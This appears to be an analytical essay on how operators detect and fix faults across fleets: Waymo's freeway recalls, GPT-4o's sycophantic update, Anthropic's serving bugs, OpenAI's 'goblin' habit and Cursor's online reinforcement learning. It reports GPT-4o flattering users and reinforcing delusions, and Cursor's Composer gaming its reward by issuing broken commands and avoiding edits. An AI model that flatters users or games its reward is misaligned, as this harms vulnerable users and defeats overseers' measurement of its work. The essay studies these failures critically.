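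Waymo restricted freeway driving again on May 19, this time until it could find and address the root causes. On June 8 it decided to recall 3,871 cars, and on June 16 it began installing new software. The new version recognised construction zones better, gave them more weight relative to other hazards, and slowed a car that might be in one. Waymo also made it easier for remote agents to help a car that had entered a construction zone.

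Waymo began returning cars to freeways on June 25, perhaps starting with those that already had the software. All the cars had it by June 29. The return was presumably gradual, since on July 29 *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (Holt, 2026) still described it as just beginning.

### Eleven more closed lanes

The problem came back in the autumn. A new recall filing, 26E086, lists eight incidents between October 1 and November 6 in which Waymos entered closed freeway lanes, according to Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. On November 6, Waymo updated its software to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes", according to Wilkins (2026), in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*. Three days later, three more cars entered coned-off lanes on US Route 101 near Burlingame.

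Potter dates the Burlingame entries to November 5, but November 9 is more likely. Rivers takes the later date from the filing, and KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026), published on November 17, places the entries in the previous week. The day after the entries, another Waymo tried to overtake police who were slowing traffic on Interstate 280 in San Francisco, and briefly drove onto the shoulder.

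California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on November 11. *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026) reports that the ban covers both testing and ordinary service. The department called the cars an "imminent hazard to public safety" because they kept entering construction zones even after the corrections that followed the May events. It will lift the ban when Waymo shows that it has fixed the problem.

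The department's authority covers only California, but the fault also affected Waymo's cars in other states. Waymo had allowed freeway driving in two areas of California and in Phoenix, Miami and Austin, according to Aguilar Prieto (2026), in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*. By November 17, it had halted freeway driving in all five areas. If Waymo waited until then to stop outside California, its cars in the other three areas could drive on freeways for up to six days after the California department judged their behaviour too dangerous.

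On November 19, Waymo filed a recall of all 4,488 of its driverless cars over the closed lanes. At the end of the month, it was still working on a final remedy. Meanwhile, it is testing on freeways with trained specialists in the cars, according to *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026).

Waymo filed a second recall that day, and this repair went more smoothly. A Waymo had followed a police officer's directions at an intersection, but something then briefly blocked the officer from view, and the car was involved in a collision. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that Waymo completed the update on November 6, almost two weeks before it filed the recall. It is too early to know whether the fix will hold.

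### Where the time went

Waymo handled the two repairs similarly until it had to decide whether its cars should keep driving in the conditions that had exposed each fault.

| Step | School buses | Freeway construction zones |
|---|---|---|
| First known event | September 22, 2025 | April 11, 2026 |
| Restriction on driving | None | After the April 20 review in Phoenix, and again on May 19 |
| First cars updated | November 5 | June 16 |
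| All cars updated | November 17 | June 29 |
| Days from first event to full coverage | 56 | 79 |
| Next reported violations | December 1 | Between October 1 and November 6 |

Waymo distributed the fixes quickly, updating every affected car in 12 days for the school bus fault and 13 days for the freeway fault. Tesla, which depends on its customers to install updates, had still not reached every car two years after its Autopilot recall. Waymo could have updated all its cars at once instead of in stages, but this would have saved at most 12 of the 56 days and exposed the whole fleet to any new mistake.

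Waymo also detected the problem quickly, at least for the buses. Its monitoring found a violation about a week after the faulty software had spread through the fleet. Most of the delay came afterwards, since Waymo took 38 days from that violation to approve the update. Owning every car gave Waymo the evidence and a quick way to fix them, but its engineers still had to work out why the cars were driving on.

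The Phoenix events show that an early report can be easy to underrate. Waymo had one entry on April 11 and began its formal review only after five more on April 19. Restricting freeway driving in the city after the first entry would have prevented the other five. But an operator that restricted its service after every odd event would spend much of its time off the road, and on April 11 nobody knew that five more would follow.

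### Why the fixes did not hold

Waymo's school bus update was supposed to stop the software from treating a stationary car as an obstacle to the bus. The Austin school district counted every violation its cameras recorded, whether it came from that mistake, a wrong answer from a remote agent, or something else. An operator that checks only whether its engineers have removed the cause they identified may call a fix successful even though violations remain almost as common.

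This is a good reason for someone outside the company to measure the outcome. Waymo probably had better records of each event than the district did, including what the software had calculated. But the district didn't need to know why cars were still passing buses to show that they were, and it had no stake in finding that the fix had worked.

Freeway construction is hard for a different reason, which is that lane closures are local and temporary. Hayek thought a central board could not keep up with facts of this kind. A road crew may put out cones at night, move them, and take them away before morning. The crew knows which lane it has closed, but Waymo may have to infer this from an out-of-date schedule or from what the car's sensors detect as it approaches. Each closure can look different, so software that handles the ones in Phoenix may fail at one in Burlingame.

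Pooling could help with this problem if the operator shared information between cars quickly enough. Three cars entered the closure near Burlingame, and unless they were driving close together, Waymo could have used the first car's mistake to keep the other two away. Musk's claim that all cars learn what one car learns usually describes an update that arrives weeks later. When a lane closes for one night, the information has to reach other cars within minutes, and it may be useless the next day. A public system through which crews reported each closure as they set it up would help every company's cars.

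It is hard to tell whether the June software ever worked, because Rivers gives no count of entries for July through September. There were eight entries in the 37 days from October 1 to November 6. At that rate, Waymo would have had about 20 in those three months, though fewer if its cars were slow to return to freeways. If there were several, the June update never fixed the problem. If there were none, it probably helped, and something changed in the autumn, such as the amount of freeway driving or the software.

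The June recall covered only Waymo's fifth-generation driving system, while the autumn recall also covered the sixth. Some of the later entries may have involved cars that the June remedy was not written for. Waymo can check this in its own records, but without a monthly count of entries and freeway miles, regulators and passengers have to rely on Waymo's account of how well each remedy performed.

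Potter reports that Waymo called the episodes "largely isolated incidents". That description fits the police traffic break better than the closed lanes, because Waymo's cars entered construction zones 13 times in April and May and 11 more times in October and November.

### Taking the whole fleet off the freeway

Restricting where cars drive can prevent harm before anyone understands the fault. Waymo did this most quickly in April 2026, after one empty car came to a flooded road with a 40-mile-an-hour speed limit. The software detected that the water might be too deep to cross, but slowed the car instead of stopping it. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo restricted all 3,791 of its driverless cars the same day. It used weather controls and map changes to keep them off faster roads when and where flooding was more likely. The company was still developing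 a final remedy when it filed the recall on May 6.

A restriction can stop the harm within hours, long before a repair is ready, if it covers all the conditions in which the fault appears. Waymo's cars stayed off freeways for 37 days in May and June. At the October and early November rate, that pause would have prevented about eight entries, though the true number depends on how much the cars would have driven.

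Waymo could do this without halting its service. Passengers could still take rides on ordinary streets, though some trips took longer. By contrast, when regulators grounded the Boeing 737 MAX, airlines could not carry passengers on those aircraft at all. Ordinary streets have their own risks, including more pedestrians, so moving trips onto them could cancel some of the benefit.

A restriction also has to cover the right places. After the April events, Waymo treated the fault mainly as a Phoenix problem, even though its freeway cars elsewhere ran the same system. If it had kept the whole fleet off freeways until the June software was ready, the seven Bay Area entries could not have happened. The argument against a fleet-wide restriction was reasonable in April, when the known failures involved planned closures in one city, but much weaker in October, after Waymo had seen the problem in a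 second region.

Waymo refused the restriction that would probably have disrupted its service the least. Austin had asked it to keep its cars off the road only while students were travelling to and from school. If this meant four hours each school day, the cars could still have driven for about 88 percent of the week. The January 12 violation happened during the morning journey to school, and the car had no passengers.

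A temporary restriction would have protected students while Waymo found out whether its update had solved the problem. Waymo could argue that it had, but the company had barely begun to collect evidence for this when it refused. With the restriction, Waymo would have lost some of its busiest hours, and other traffic would have continued to pass buses. Later in January, a Waymo struck a child near a school in Santa Monica, California, leaving her with minor injuries. That crash did not involve the school bus fault, but it illustrates the risk of testing a repair on streets near schools.

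While the cars stay off freeways, the fleet learns less because Waymo collects no new records of how its driverless software behaves there. Tests with specialists in the cars can replace some of those records, but a few test cars will meet far fewer closures than the whole fleet would. After so many failures, a few successful trips past the cones would not be convincing. If cars had been entering closed lanes once in every hundred encounters with closures, Waymo would need about 300 encounters without an entry to be 95 percent confident that it had improved.

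The decision to stop can also come too late if the operator makes it alone. Waymo had eight entries over five weeks in the autumn and responded with a change that kept its cars on the freeway. After three more entries, the California department intervened within two days. The department had far less data than Waymo, but it could see without a diagnosis that the earlier corrections had failed. Waymo would lose business by stopping, so it had a stronger reason to believe that one more change would be enough.

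These decisions will matter more as the fleet grows. In October 2026, Claims Journal carried reports that Waymo planned to expand to 20,000 cars, about six and a half times as many as the school bus recall covered. In a fleet that size, a fault as common per car would lead to its first five citations in four days instead of nearly four weeks. But if the repair still took eight weeks, the fleet would receive nearly 80 citations instead of 12.

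## ChatGPT's flattering update of April 2025

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing a new version of GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it told people what they wanted to hear. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company began withdrawing it on April 28.

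When Waymo's cars drove past school buses, nobody doubted that this was a fault. But many people enjoyed ChatGPT's flattery, so some of OpenAI's main measures of success improved as the model got worse.

### How OpenAI builds and tests an update

An update begins with a base model that has already learned to predict text. Engineers first train it to imitate good answers written by people or by other models. Then, during reinforcement learning, the model answers prompts and OpenAI scores the answers with several reward signals. The signals measure whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether users like it, and whether it follows the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for its models' behaviour. Training makes high-scoring answers more likely, so the weight of each signal shapes how the model behaves.

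Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*. They report that engineers made many candidates for the April update and kept the handful that scored best on intelligence and safety. Staff called the winning candidate HH.

| Check | What it examined | Result for HH |
|---|---|---|
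| Offline tests | Answers to fixed sets of prompts, covering subjects such as maths, coding and personality | Generally good, but no test measured sycophancy |
| Safety tests | Mainly help for malicious users, plus answers on subjects such as suicide and health | Among the best candidates |
| Expert testers | How the model seemed to staff who spent time talking to it | Some felt that it was slightly off |
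| Trial on a small share of users | Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use | Users liked it and were more likely to return each day |

The testers' objection may have been more specific than "slightly off." Employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found HH too eager to prolong conversations and praise users, and set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. OpenAI says its hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if the team's worries were never recorded as a formal test result.

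OpenAI weighed the testers' doubts against the favourable figures and released HH, a decision it later described as "the wrong call". Willison (2025), in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, considered this the company's biggest mistake. The testers could advise against the release but could not veto it. In what Sah and Stiglitz called a hierarchy, every reviewer must approve, so the testers' doubts would have stopped the release.

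### How thumbs-up ratings can reward flattery

The April update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. This was reasonable to try, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But users sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them to one that corrects them.

Suppose the older signals score an honest answer at 0.8 and a flattering one at 0.6, while users' ratings score them at 0.5 and 0.9. If the ratings have weight w and the older signals have weight 1 − w, the honest answer scores 0.8 − 0.3w in total and the flattering one scores 0.6 + 0.3w. Once w exceeds one third, training favours the flattering answer, even if the older signals penalise flattery as much as they did before.

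Several small changes can together have the same effect. If three changes each add 0.12 to w, any one of them leaves the honest answer ahead, but all three raise w to 0.36 and put the flattering answer ahead. OpenAI's early assessment was similarly that its changes to how the model used feedback, memory and recent data had each looked beneficial alone, but together may have weakened the main signal restraining sycophancy.

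OpenAI had just trained the model to earn thumbs-up ratings, and it judged the model partly by those same ratings in the trial on users. The trial was therefore poorly suited to catching the flattery, however many people took part.

Because its revenue figures were misleading, Bing counted how often people came back. HH would have done better on that measure too. A person may come back the next day because ChatGPT solved a problem or because it called a bad idea brilliant, and the count doesn't distinguish between the two.

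### Who noticed first

Staff suspected a problem before the release, and the public seems to have noticed it before the company's monitoring detected it. Fortune reported that users posted examples of absurd praise over the weekend, including enthusiastic encouragement for someone who claimed to feel like both "god" and a "prophet". By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had acknowledged the problem and promised fixes, according to BGR's *The ChatGPT Personality Update That Drove Everyone Crazy Was Finally Fixed*.

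OpenAI says it spent those two days watching "early usage and internal signals, including user feedback". These included both the company's own measurements and public complaints, so the measurements may have helped reveal the problem. But OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, and its trial results had favored the update. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* also thanks "everyone who's spoken up", and CNN (2025) reported that the company withdrew the update after users shared screenshots.

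Altman and other executives had received an earlier warning in March, in emails from people who believed that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had and was explaining mysteries of the universe to them. Altman asked staff to investigate. The emails arrived weeks before HH, so HH cannot have been the whole problem.

### Why so many conversations revealed so little

About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. OpenAI later estimated that 0.07 percent of its weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. At that rate, 500 million users would include 350,000 people with such signs each week, or about 35 a minute. By the detection formula, engineers who needed five examples could have found them within seconds.

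OpenAI's investigators searched for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but they did not yet search conversations for signs of psychological distress. Having more users would therefore not have helped the company detect that distress.

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) makes the fair defence that such conversations are hard to find even when someone looks. The company estimated that only 0.01 percent of messages showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. If a detector caught 90 percent of those messages and wrongly flagged 1 percent of the rest, a million messages would produce 90 correct alerts and 9,999 false ones, so more than 99 percent of its alerts would be wrong.

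That defence is much weaker for flattery, which was common enough for users to notice within a day or two. OpenAI later measured flattery in a random sample of ChatGPT's answers. If it had done so during the trial of HH, it could have compared how flattering the new and old versions were before release.

### A quick rollback to another flattering version

OpenAI acted fast once it decided that HH was a mistake. Late on Sunday it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives with every conversation. Changing the prompt is quicker than retraining but usually has less effect. On Monday the company began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. HH had been available to everyone for about four days.

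OpenAI replaced it with a version from late March, which staff called GG. Altman had written publicly that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that GG was one of them. A rollback can remove only faults introduced after the version it restores, so this one could not remove any sycophancy already in GG. OpenAI went back no further because it wanted to keep GG's improvements in maths, science and coding.

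Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, asked at the time, in *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now?*, what a sycophancy test would have shown if the company had run one. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (August 2025) provides part of the answer. It gives the latest GPT-4o a sycophancy score of 0.145, compared with 0.052 for the main version of its successor, GPT-5. In early trials on real traffic, sycophantic answers were 69 percent less common with GPT-5 than with GPT-4o among free users, and 75 percent less common among paying users. GPT-4o was therefore still giving three to four times as many sycophantic answers as GPT-5 more than three months after the rollback.

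GPT-5 became the default in August, but many users missed the old model's warmth. OpenAI soon restored GPT-4o for paying customers, according to *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026). Users had objected loudly to HH, the April update, because its praise was ridiculous, but some of them wanted GPT-4o's milder flattery back.

### Harm over weeks and months

A few screenshots were enough to expose HH, but a long conversation can go wrong without any single answer looking outrageous. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises while talking with ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died. Some of these people had talked with it for many hours a day over weeks or months.

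Adam Raine, a California teenager, began discussing suicide with ChatGPT in March 2025, before HH existed, and died by suicide in April. His parents sued OpenAI on August 26, as Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) reported. OpenAI then acknowledged that its safeguards could "degrade" in long conversations. Earlier in August, OpenAI had admitted in *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) that GPT-4o sometimes failed to recognise signs of delusion or emotional dependency.

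Other families and users also sued, and in February 2026 a California court coordinated twelve cases in which plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions and endorsed suicidal thoughts, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). By July there were about two dozen cases, and lawyers expected at least 50, Swift (2026) reports in *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*. In October eight state attorneys general filed their own suits. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) explain in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that the states cite sycophancy as evidence that OpenAI manipulated users to increase engagement.

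These are still allegations. The judge in the coordinated cases was still approving the plaintiffs' legal team in August 2026, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026), so a finding on what caused the harm is probably a long way off.

OpenAI can reasonably point out that some people in any population of hundreds of millions will have a crisis, whatever software they use. Its estimate of 0.07 percent does not distinguish people whom ChatGPT harmed from people who were already ill. A study by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology found that the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average, but that may be because unhappy people talk to chatbots more.

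A central operator is unusually well placed to settle this. OpenAI already gave some users new versions and compared them with other users. If it had chosen those users at random and tracked signs of distress in both groups for several months, it could have learned whether a more flattering model made people more distressed. A trial that lasts a few days and counts ratings would miss such an effect.

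### What OpenAI changed

After the rollback, OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process and to let behaviour problems block a release, even when the only evidence was testers' judgement. It also planned to let volunteers try some updates early and to publish fuller release notes.

The company soon used one of the new tests when it made GPT-5 "warmer and friendlier", and announced that internal tests showed no rise in sycophancy. *Mob Rule and Sycophancy*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, quotes the announcement, and the developer who started it complained that "Great question!" was appearing in answers where it hadn't before. The phrase may be harmless, but the test evidently did not measure everything that users noticed.

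OpenAI also used a sycophancy score as a reward when it trained GPT-5. This probably reduced flattery, since sycophancy fell sharply in real traffic. But if the company judges the finished model with the same kind of score, it risks repeating the mistake it made with thumbs-up ratings, because the model may learn to avoid the flattery the scorer detects and keep subtler forms.

The October 2025 update to GPT-5 is a better test of whether the changes addressed the more serious harms. OpenAI used automated scoring and outside clinicians to evaluate it on conversations chosen to be difficult.

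| Subject of the conversations | Answers that met OpenAI's standard, August GPT-5 | October GPT-5 | Clinicians' count of undesired answers, compared with GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar symptoms | 27% | 92% | 39% fewer |
| Self-harm and suicide | 77% | 91% | 52% fewer |
| Emotional reliance on ChatGPT | 50% | 97% | 42% fewer |

The August model had already learned to flatter less, but it met the standard in only about a quarter of the hardest conversations about psychosis and mania, so reducing flattery was apparently not enough. The clinicians' ratings also showed a smaller improvement than the automated scores did, though the clinicians compared the new model with GPT-4o instead of the August GPT-5. They agreed with one another only 71 to 77 percent of the time, so even experts would give somewhat inconsistent feedback for training.

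Long conversations were still a problem in 2026. In May, OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) introduced short notes that carry warning signs from one conversation to the next. In long conversations involving suicide or self-harm, safe responses "improved by 50%". OpenAI does not give the starting rate, so the rise could have been from 40 to 60 percent or from 60 to 90 percent, which would leave very different numbers of people at risk. The company called recognising such risks "a difficult, long-term challenge".

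OpenAI has also begun to estimate, before launching a model, how often it will misbehave in real traffic. In its system card for GPT-5.4 Thinking, OpenAI says that earlier research could predict whether a model would cause a very large increase in misbehavior, but warns that the full range of real conversations is hard to reproduce.

The company still looks at whether people come back daily, weekly or monthly. In October 2025 the head of ChatGPT, Nick Turley, told staff that the safer model was not connecting with users, and linked to a memo that set a goal of 5 percent more daily users by the end of the year. The following month, Axios' *The risks of giving ChatGPT more personality* (2025) reported that another update had made ChatGPT warmer. Such a goal gives managers a reason to overrule testers again, although a company can count visits and still refuse to release a flattering model.

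### What rival chatbots offered

OpenAI's rival Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, had developed a test for sycophancy in 2022, and academic researchers published others from 2023. OpenAI could have used these published tests without anyone's private data, whereas airlines needed one another's confidential reports.

Users could also compare ChatGPT with other chatbots. After the rollback, a CNN reporter asked ChatGPT whether she was a god and got a long answer that allowed for a metaphorical sense. Elon Musk's chatbot Grok began its answer with "Nah, you're not a god". One question is weak evidence about either model, but people who ask two systems for advice may notice when one is too agreeable, while people who confide only in ChatGPT can't make that comparison.

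Being able to switch protects users only if they want to leave. Many of the people most affected by the flattery came back every day, and some paying customers wanted GPT-4o even after a less flattering model was available. Alchian's mechanism, in which customers abandon the worse product, works poorly when the fault is part of what attracts them. Competition may even have made the problem worse, since Turley blamed "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" in a message to staff.

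Rivals have not found a complete solution either. In *FIGS*, Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026) tested eight widely used models in September 2026 with a simulated user who kept pressing for a preferred answer over five messages. The models tended to give in, or to become cold and dismissive when told to put accuracy first. The researchers chose difficult scenarios, so these failures are probably less common in everyday use.

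FIGS scores flattery and empathy separately because a test of flattery alone would count a cold answer as an improvement. OpenAI's customers complained of similar coldness in GPT-5. Someone who has just lost a job may need both sympathy and an honest opinion of a risky business plan, and a model can fail at either.

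## Patching AI models and training them from use

OpenAI could withdraw its flattering version of ChatGPT within a day because it knew which update to blame. Anthropic had a harder problem in August 2025, when customers began complaining that Claude was giving worse answers. The complaints were inconsistent, and no single change explained them. According to Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025), the cause was three overlapping faults in the servers and software that run Claude, not in the models.

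| Fault | What happened | Began | Ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routing error | Some requests for Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for a longer context window | August 5 | Fix began September 4, finished by September 18 |
| Misconfigured servers | Thai or Chinese characters appeared in English answers, and errors in code | August 25 | August 28 for Opus 4 and 4.1, September 2 for Sonnet 4 |
| Compiler fault | The software sometimes discarded the likeliest next word | August 25 or 26 | September 4 for Haiku 3.5, September 12 for Opus 3 |

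Sonnet, Opus and Haiku are Claude models of different sizes. A context window is the amount of text a model can process at once.

The routing error at first affected 0.8 percent of Sonnet 4 requests. On August 29 Anthropic made a routine change to how it spread work across servers, and two days later the share reached 16 percent in the worst hour, as InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) also reports. About 30 percent of the people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server. Their next messages tended to go to the same server, so some people got many bad answers in a row while others noticed nothing.

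The compiler fault was the hardest to find. Claude writes by calculating a probability for each possible next word, or piece of a word, and choosing among the most likely. To save time, the servers used an approximate method to find these candidates. A bug in the compiler, which translates programs into instructions for the chip, could make that method return completely wrong results. In December 2024 engineers had added a workaround for a related problem, which happened to hide the bug. They removed it on August 26 because they believed they had fixed the underlying cause. After that, the same prompt could work once and fail the next time, and even turning on debugging tools could change the result.

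Anthropic eventually replaced the approximate method with an exact one that was slightly less efficient. It also undid the change for Sonnet 4 as a precaution, although it could not reproduce the fault there. On September 9, Anthropic listed two faults as resolved in its public incident log, *Model output quality* (2025). Three days later it added that the second fault also affected Opus 3.

### Tests, privacy and three kinds of chip

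The routing error lasted a month, probably because most of the misrouted requests still got plausible-looking answers, which left engineers no obvious events to count. Rarity does not explain the delay, since the error affected 0.8 percent of requests, or one in 125.

Suppose users dislike 5 percent of ordinary answers and 10 percent of answers from the wrong servers. If 0.8 percent of requests are misrouted, the overall rate of disliked answers rises only to 5.04 percent. To detect that increase at three standard deviations, engineers would need ratings for about 2.8 million answers. If 16 percent were misrouted, they would need about 7,000. If they sorted the ratings by type of server, they would need only about 180 from the wrong servers. Sorting requires by far the fewest ratings, but somebody has to suspect the servers before trying it.

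Anthropic's standard tests missed the faults partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so its final score barely changes. The company also did not run its quality tests continuously on the servers customers were using, where they might have caught the routing error. It promised to start.

Privacy rules also slowed the search. In a passage quoted by Willison, Anthropic says its engineers had limited access to conversations, "in particular when those interactions are not reported to us as feedback". The argument for a single operator depends on the operator being able to see what happens to every copy. Anthropic's servers process every conversation, but people tell Claude about their illnesses, marriages and employers, so there are good reasons to keep engineers from reading those conversations. The company therefore relied on users to report bad answers, much as aviation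 regulators rely on pilots' reports.

Reading more conversations would have helped most with the routing error, where engineers did not know what to look for. It would have helped less with the compiler fault, because repeating a failed prompt might produce a good answer. A program can search for stray Thai characters without anyone reading the conversations, and Anthropic has added such a check.

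Automated analysis can also find broader patterns without giving people free access to the text. Anthropic later let outside research groups design their own studies and ran each one on about 250,000 Claude conversations. Its legal and privacy teams reviewed the designs, though the company says it did not favour questions likely to make it look good. Captain Compliance's *Inside 750,000 Claude Conversations* lists friction in nearly half of the conversations among the findings. This is a useful way to study how people use Claude, but because Anthropic kept the raw data and reviewed every output, it is a weak outside check on a fault the company would prefer to hide.

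Anthropic runs Claude on chips from Amazon, Google and NVIDIA, each of which needs its own adjustments. The misconfiguration and the compiler fault affected only Google's chips, so the variety of hardware limited the damage. It also added to the confusion, because two customers could send the same request to the same model and disagree about whether anything was wrong.

### Three more faults in Claude Code

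In the spring of 2026 users complained again, this time about Claude Code. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes:

- On March 4 Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium, because long periods of thinking could make the screen appear frozen. It reversed the change on April 7.
- On March 26 it released a change that should have cleared Claude's old reasoning once from any session left idle for an hour. A bug cleared it again at every later turn, so Claude forgot why it had made its earlier edits. Anthropic fixed this on April 10.
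- On April 16 it told Claude to write no more than 25 words between actions. A broader set of tests later showed a 3 percent drop in one measure of quality, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction on April 20.

Anthropic deliberately lowered the default reasoning effort because its tests had shown slightly worse results but much shorter waits, and it expected users to prefer that tradeoff. Users could switch back, but most kept the default even after Anthropic made the setting more prominent. A central operator's choice of default can therefore determine what nearly everyone uses, even when they are free to change it.

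The memory bug got past human and automated code reviews, several kinds of test, and Anthropic's staff. Many employees were not using the public version of the tool. An unrelated change to how the tool displayed Claude's thinking also hid the bug in most sessions, including some where staff tested the public version. Employees were therefore a poor first group for a staged rollout. Anthropic has since promised that more of them will use the exact public version.

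Finding the cause took more than a week. Afterwards, engineers asked two Claude models to review the faulty change. Opus 4.7 found the bug when it had all the related code, while the older Opus 4.6 did not. One bug is a small sample, but better AI reviewers could shorten the search for a cause, the step that delayed Anthropic most.

The tests Anthropic promised in 2025 would probably have done little to prevent these problems, because the servers were working normally. Waymo's school bus update had likewise removed only one cause of the violations.

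InfoQ (2026) describes an audit by a user, Stella Laurenzo, of 6,852 Claude Code session files containing 234,760 actions. Laurenzo found that Claude had shifted from studying code before changing it to making changes first. Anthropic has not confirmed everything in the audit, but the symptoms Laurenzo reported closely match the faults Anthropic found. The company had vastly more sessions than Laurenzo did, yet it said that users who sent feedback or posted reproducible examples had made the repairs possible.

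### A habit that survived into the next model

A habit that a model picks up in training can last longer than a faulty server setting, which engineers can undo in hours. OpenAI found this when its models began to mention goblins. After GPT-5.1 came out in November 2025, users complained that it was overfamiliar, and staff checked for verbal tics. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175 percent. The rise did not seem alarming, and the company found the cause only after releasing GPT-5.4 the following year.

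Sorting the conversations showed that ChatGPT's optional "Nerdy" personality produced 2.5 percent of all responses but 66.7 percent of the mentions of goblins. Its rate per response was about 78 times that of the rest of ChatGPT. A reward signal meant to encourage playful language had given higher scores to answers that mentioned such creatures. OpenAI applied the signal only to the Nerdy personality, but the habit spread to other answers. It could also spread because OpenAI reused its models' answers as training examples.

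OpenAI removed the reward and filtered the training data, but it had already started training GPT-5.5, which had the same habit. The company had to add an instruction to its coding tool, Codex, to suppress the habit. Mentions of goblins do little harm and are easy to count, but a tendency to sound too certain could spread the same way and take much longer to identify.

### Learning from the Tab key

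Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, uses customers' reactions to retrain its models several times a day. Its Tab model suggests a programmer's next edit, which the programmer can accept by pressing the Tab key. By September 2025 the model was handling more than 400 million requests a day. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, by Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, explains how the company learns from these requests.

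Suppose Cursor wants the model to offer a suggestion only when the programmer is at least 25 percent likely to accept it. It can give the model 0.75 points for an accepted suggestion, take away 0.25 for a rejected one, and give nothing when the model makes no suggestion. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected score for making a suggestion is

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25.

This is positive only when p is above 25 percent, so a model that maximises its score will otherwise suggest nothing. Cursor's actual formula also includes other factors, such as the suggestion's length.

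Training changes the model's parameters in the direction that raises the average score J fastest, which is

∇J = E[R ∇ log π(a | s)].

Here π(a | s) is the probability that the model makes suggestion a when the code is in state s, R is the resulting score, and E is an average over the current model's suggestions. Reactions to an older model's suggestions give a less reliable direction, because the current model would make different suggestions. Cursor therefore has to keep releasing the latest version to collect new reactions. Releasing a version and collecting reactions to it took 1.5 to 2 hours.

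The resulting model made 21 percent fewer suggestions, and programmers accepted them at a 28 percent higher rate. If programmers worked as much as before, the number of accepted suggestions rose by only about 1 percent (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). If they had previously accepted 30 percent of suggestions, the number they rejected fell by about 30 percent. The main gain was fewer interruptions, which is useful, but less so than better suggestions would be.

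Pressing Tab to accept a suggestion shows what a programmer wanted at that moment. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes an open-source version of the method, which counts a suggestion as rejected if the programmer does something else or waits ten seconds. It therefore records a rejection when someone thinks for eleven seconds before accepting, and an approval even if someone deletes the accepted suggestion a minute later. The model also can't learn from these reactions that a suggestion contains a security hole nobody will notice for months.

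### Cheating on live feedback

In March 2026 Cursor described using a similar method for Composer, a model that carries out longer programming tasks. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that the company could release a new version as often as every five hours, after checking it against standard tests. Cursor used measures that were more informative than a single keystroke. In a comparison of versions, 2.28 percent more of the model's edits stayed in the code, and users sent 3.13 percent fewer dissatisfied replies. These improvements are small, but an operator that can make them every few weeks will soon have a much better product.

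Composer also learned to exploit the scoring. Cursor had been discarding examples in which the model incorrectly used a tool, such as the command for reading a file. Composer began issuing broken commands on tasks it was likely to fail, which let it avoid a bad score. Cursor then started counting those examples as failures. Later, Composer learned to avoid penalties for risky edits by asking the user a question instead of writing code. Engineers noticed that the model was making fewer and fewer edits and changed the scoring formula.

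Cursor's team argues that cheating is harder with real users than in a simulation, because people who need working code will complain when they don't get it. The argument is good for programming, where users can often run the code and see whether it works. It is weaker for ChatGPT's flattering update, which many users liked, and for faults that emerge slowly. If a security hole is discovered two months after Composer wrote it, Cursor may have released nearly 300 newer versions, and nobody can be sure whether the current one would make the same mistake.

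### AI workers that share every lesson

Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster who interviews AI researchers, expects companies to extend this kind of learning to entire jobs. He opens his January 2025 essay *What fully automated firms will look like* by arguing that people pay too much attention to how clever one AI will be and too little to what many can do together (quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The wisdom of Dwarkesh*, 2025). A company can copy software as often as it likes and combine what the copies know, whereas it cannot duplicate its best engineer.

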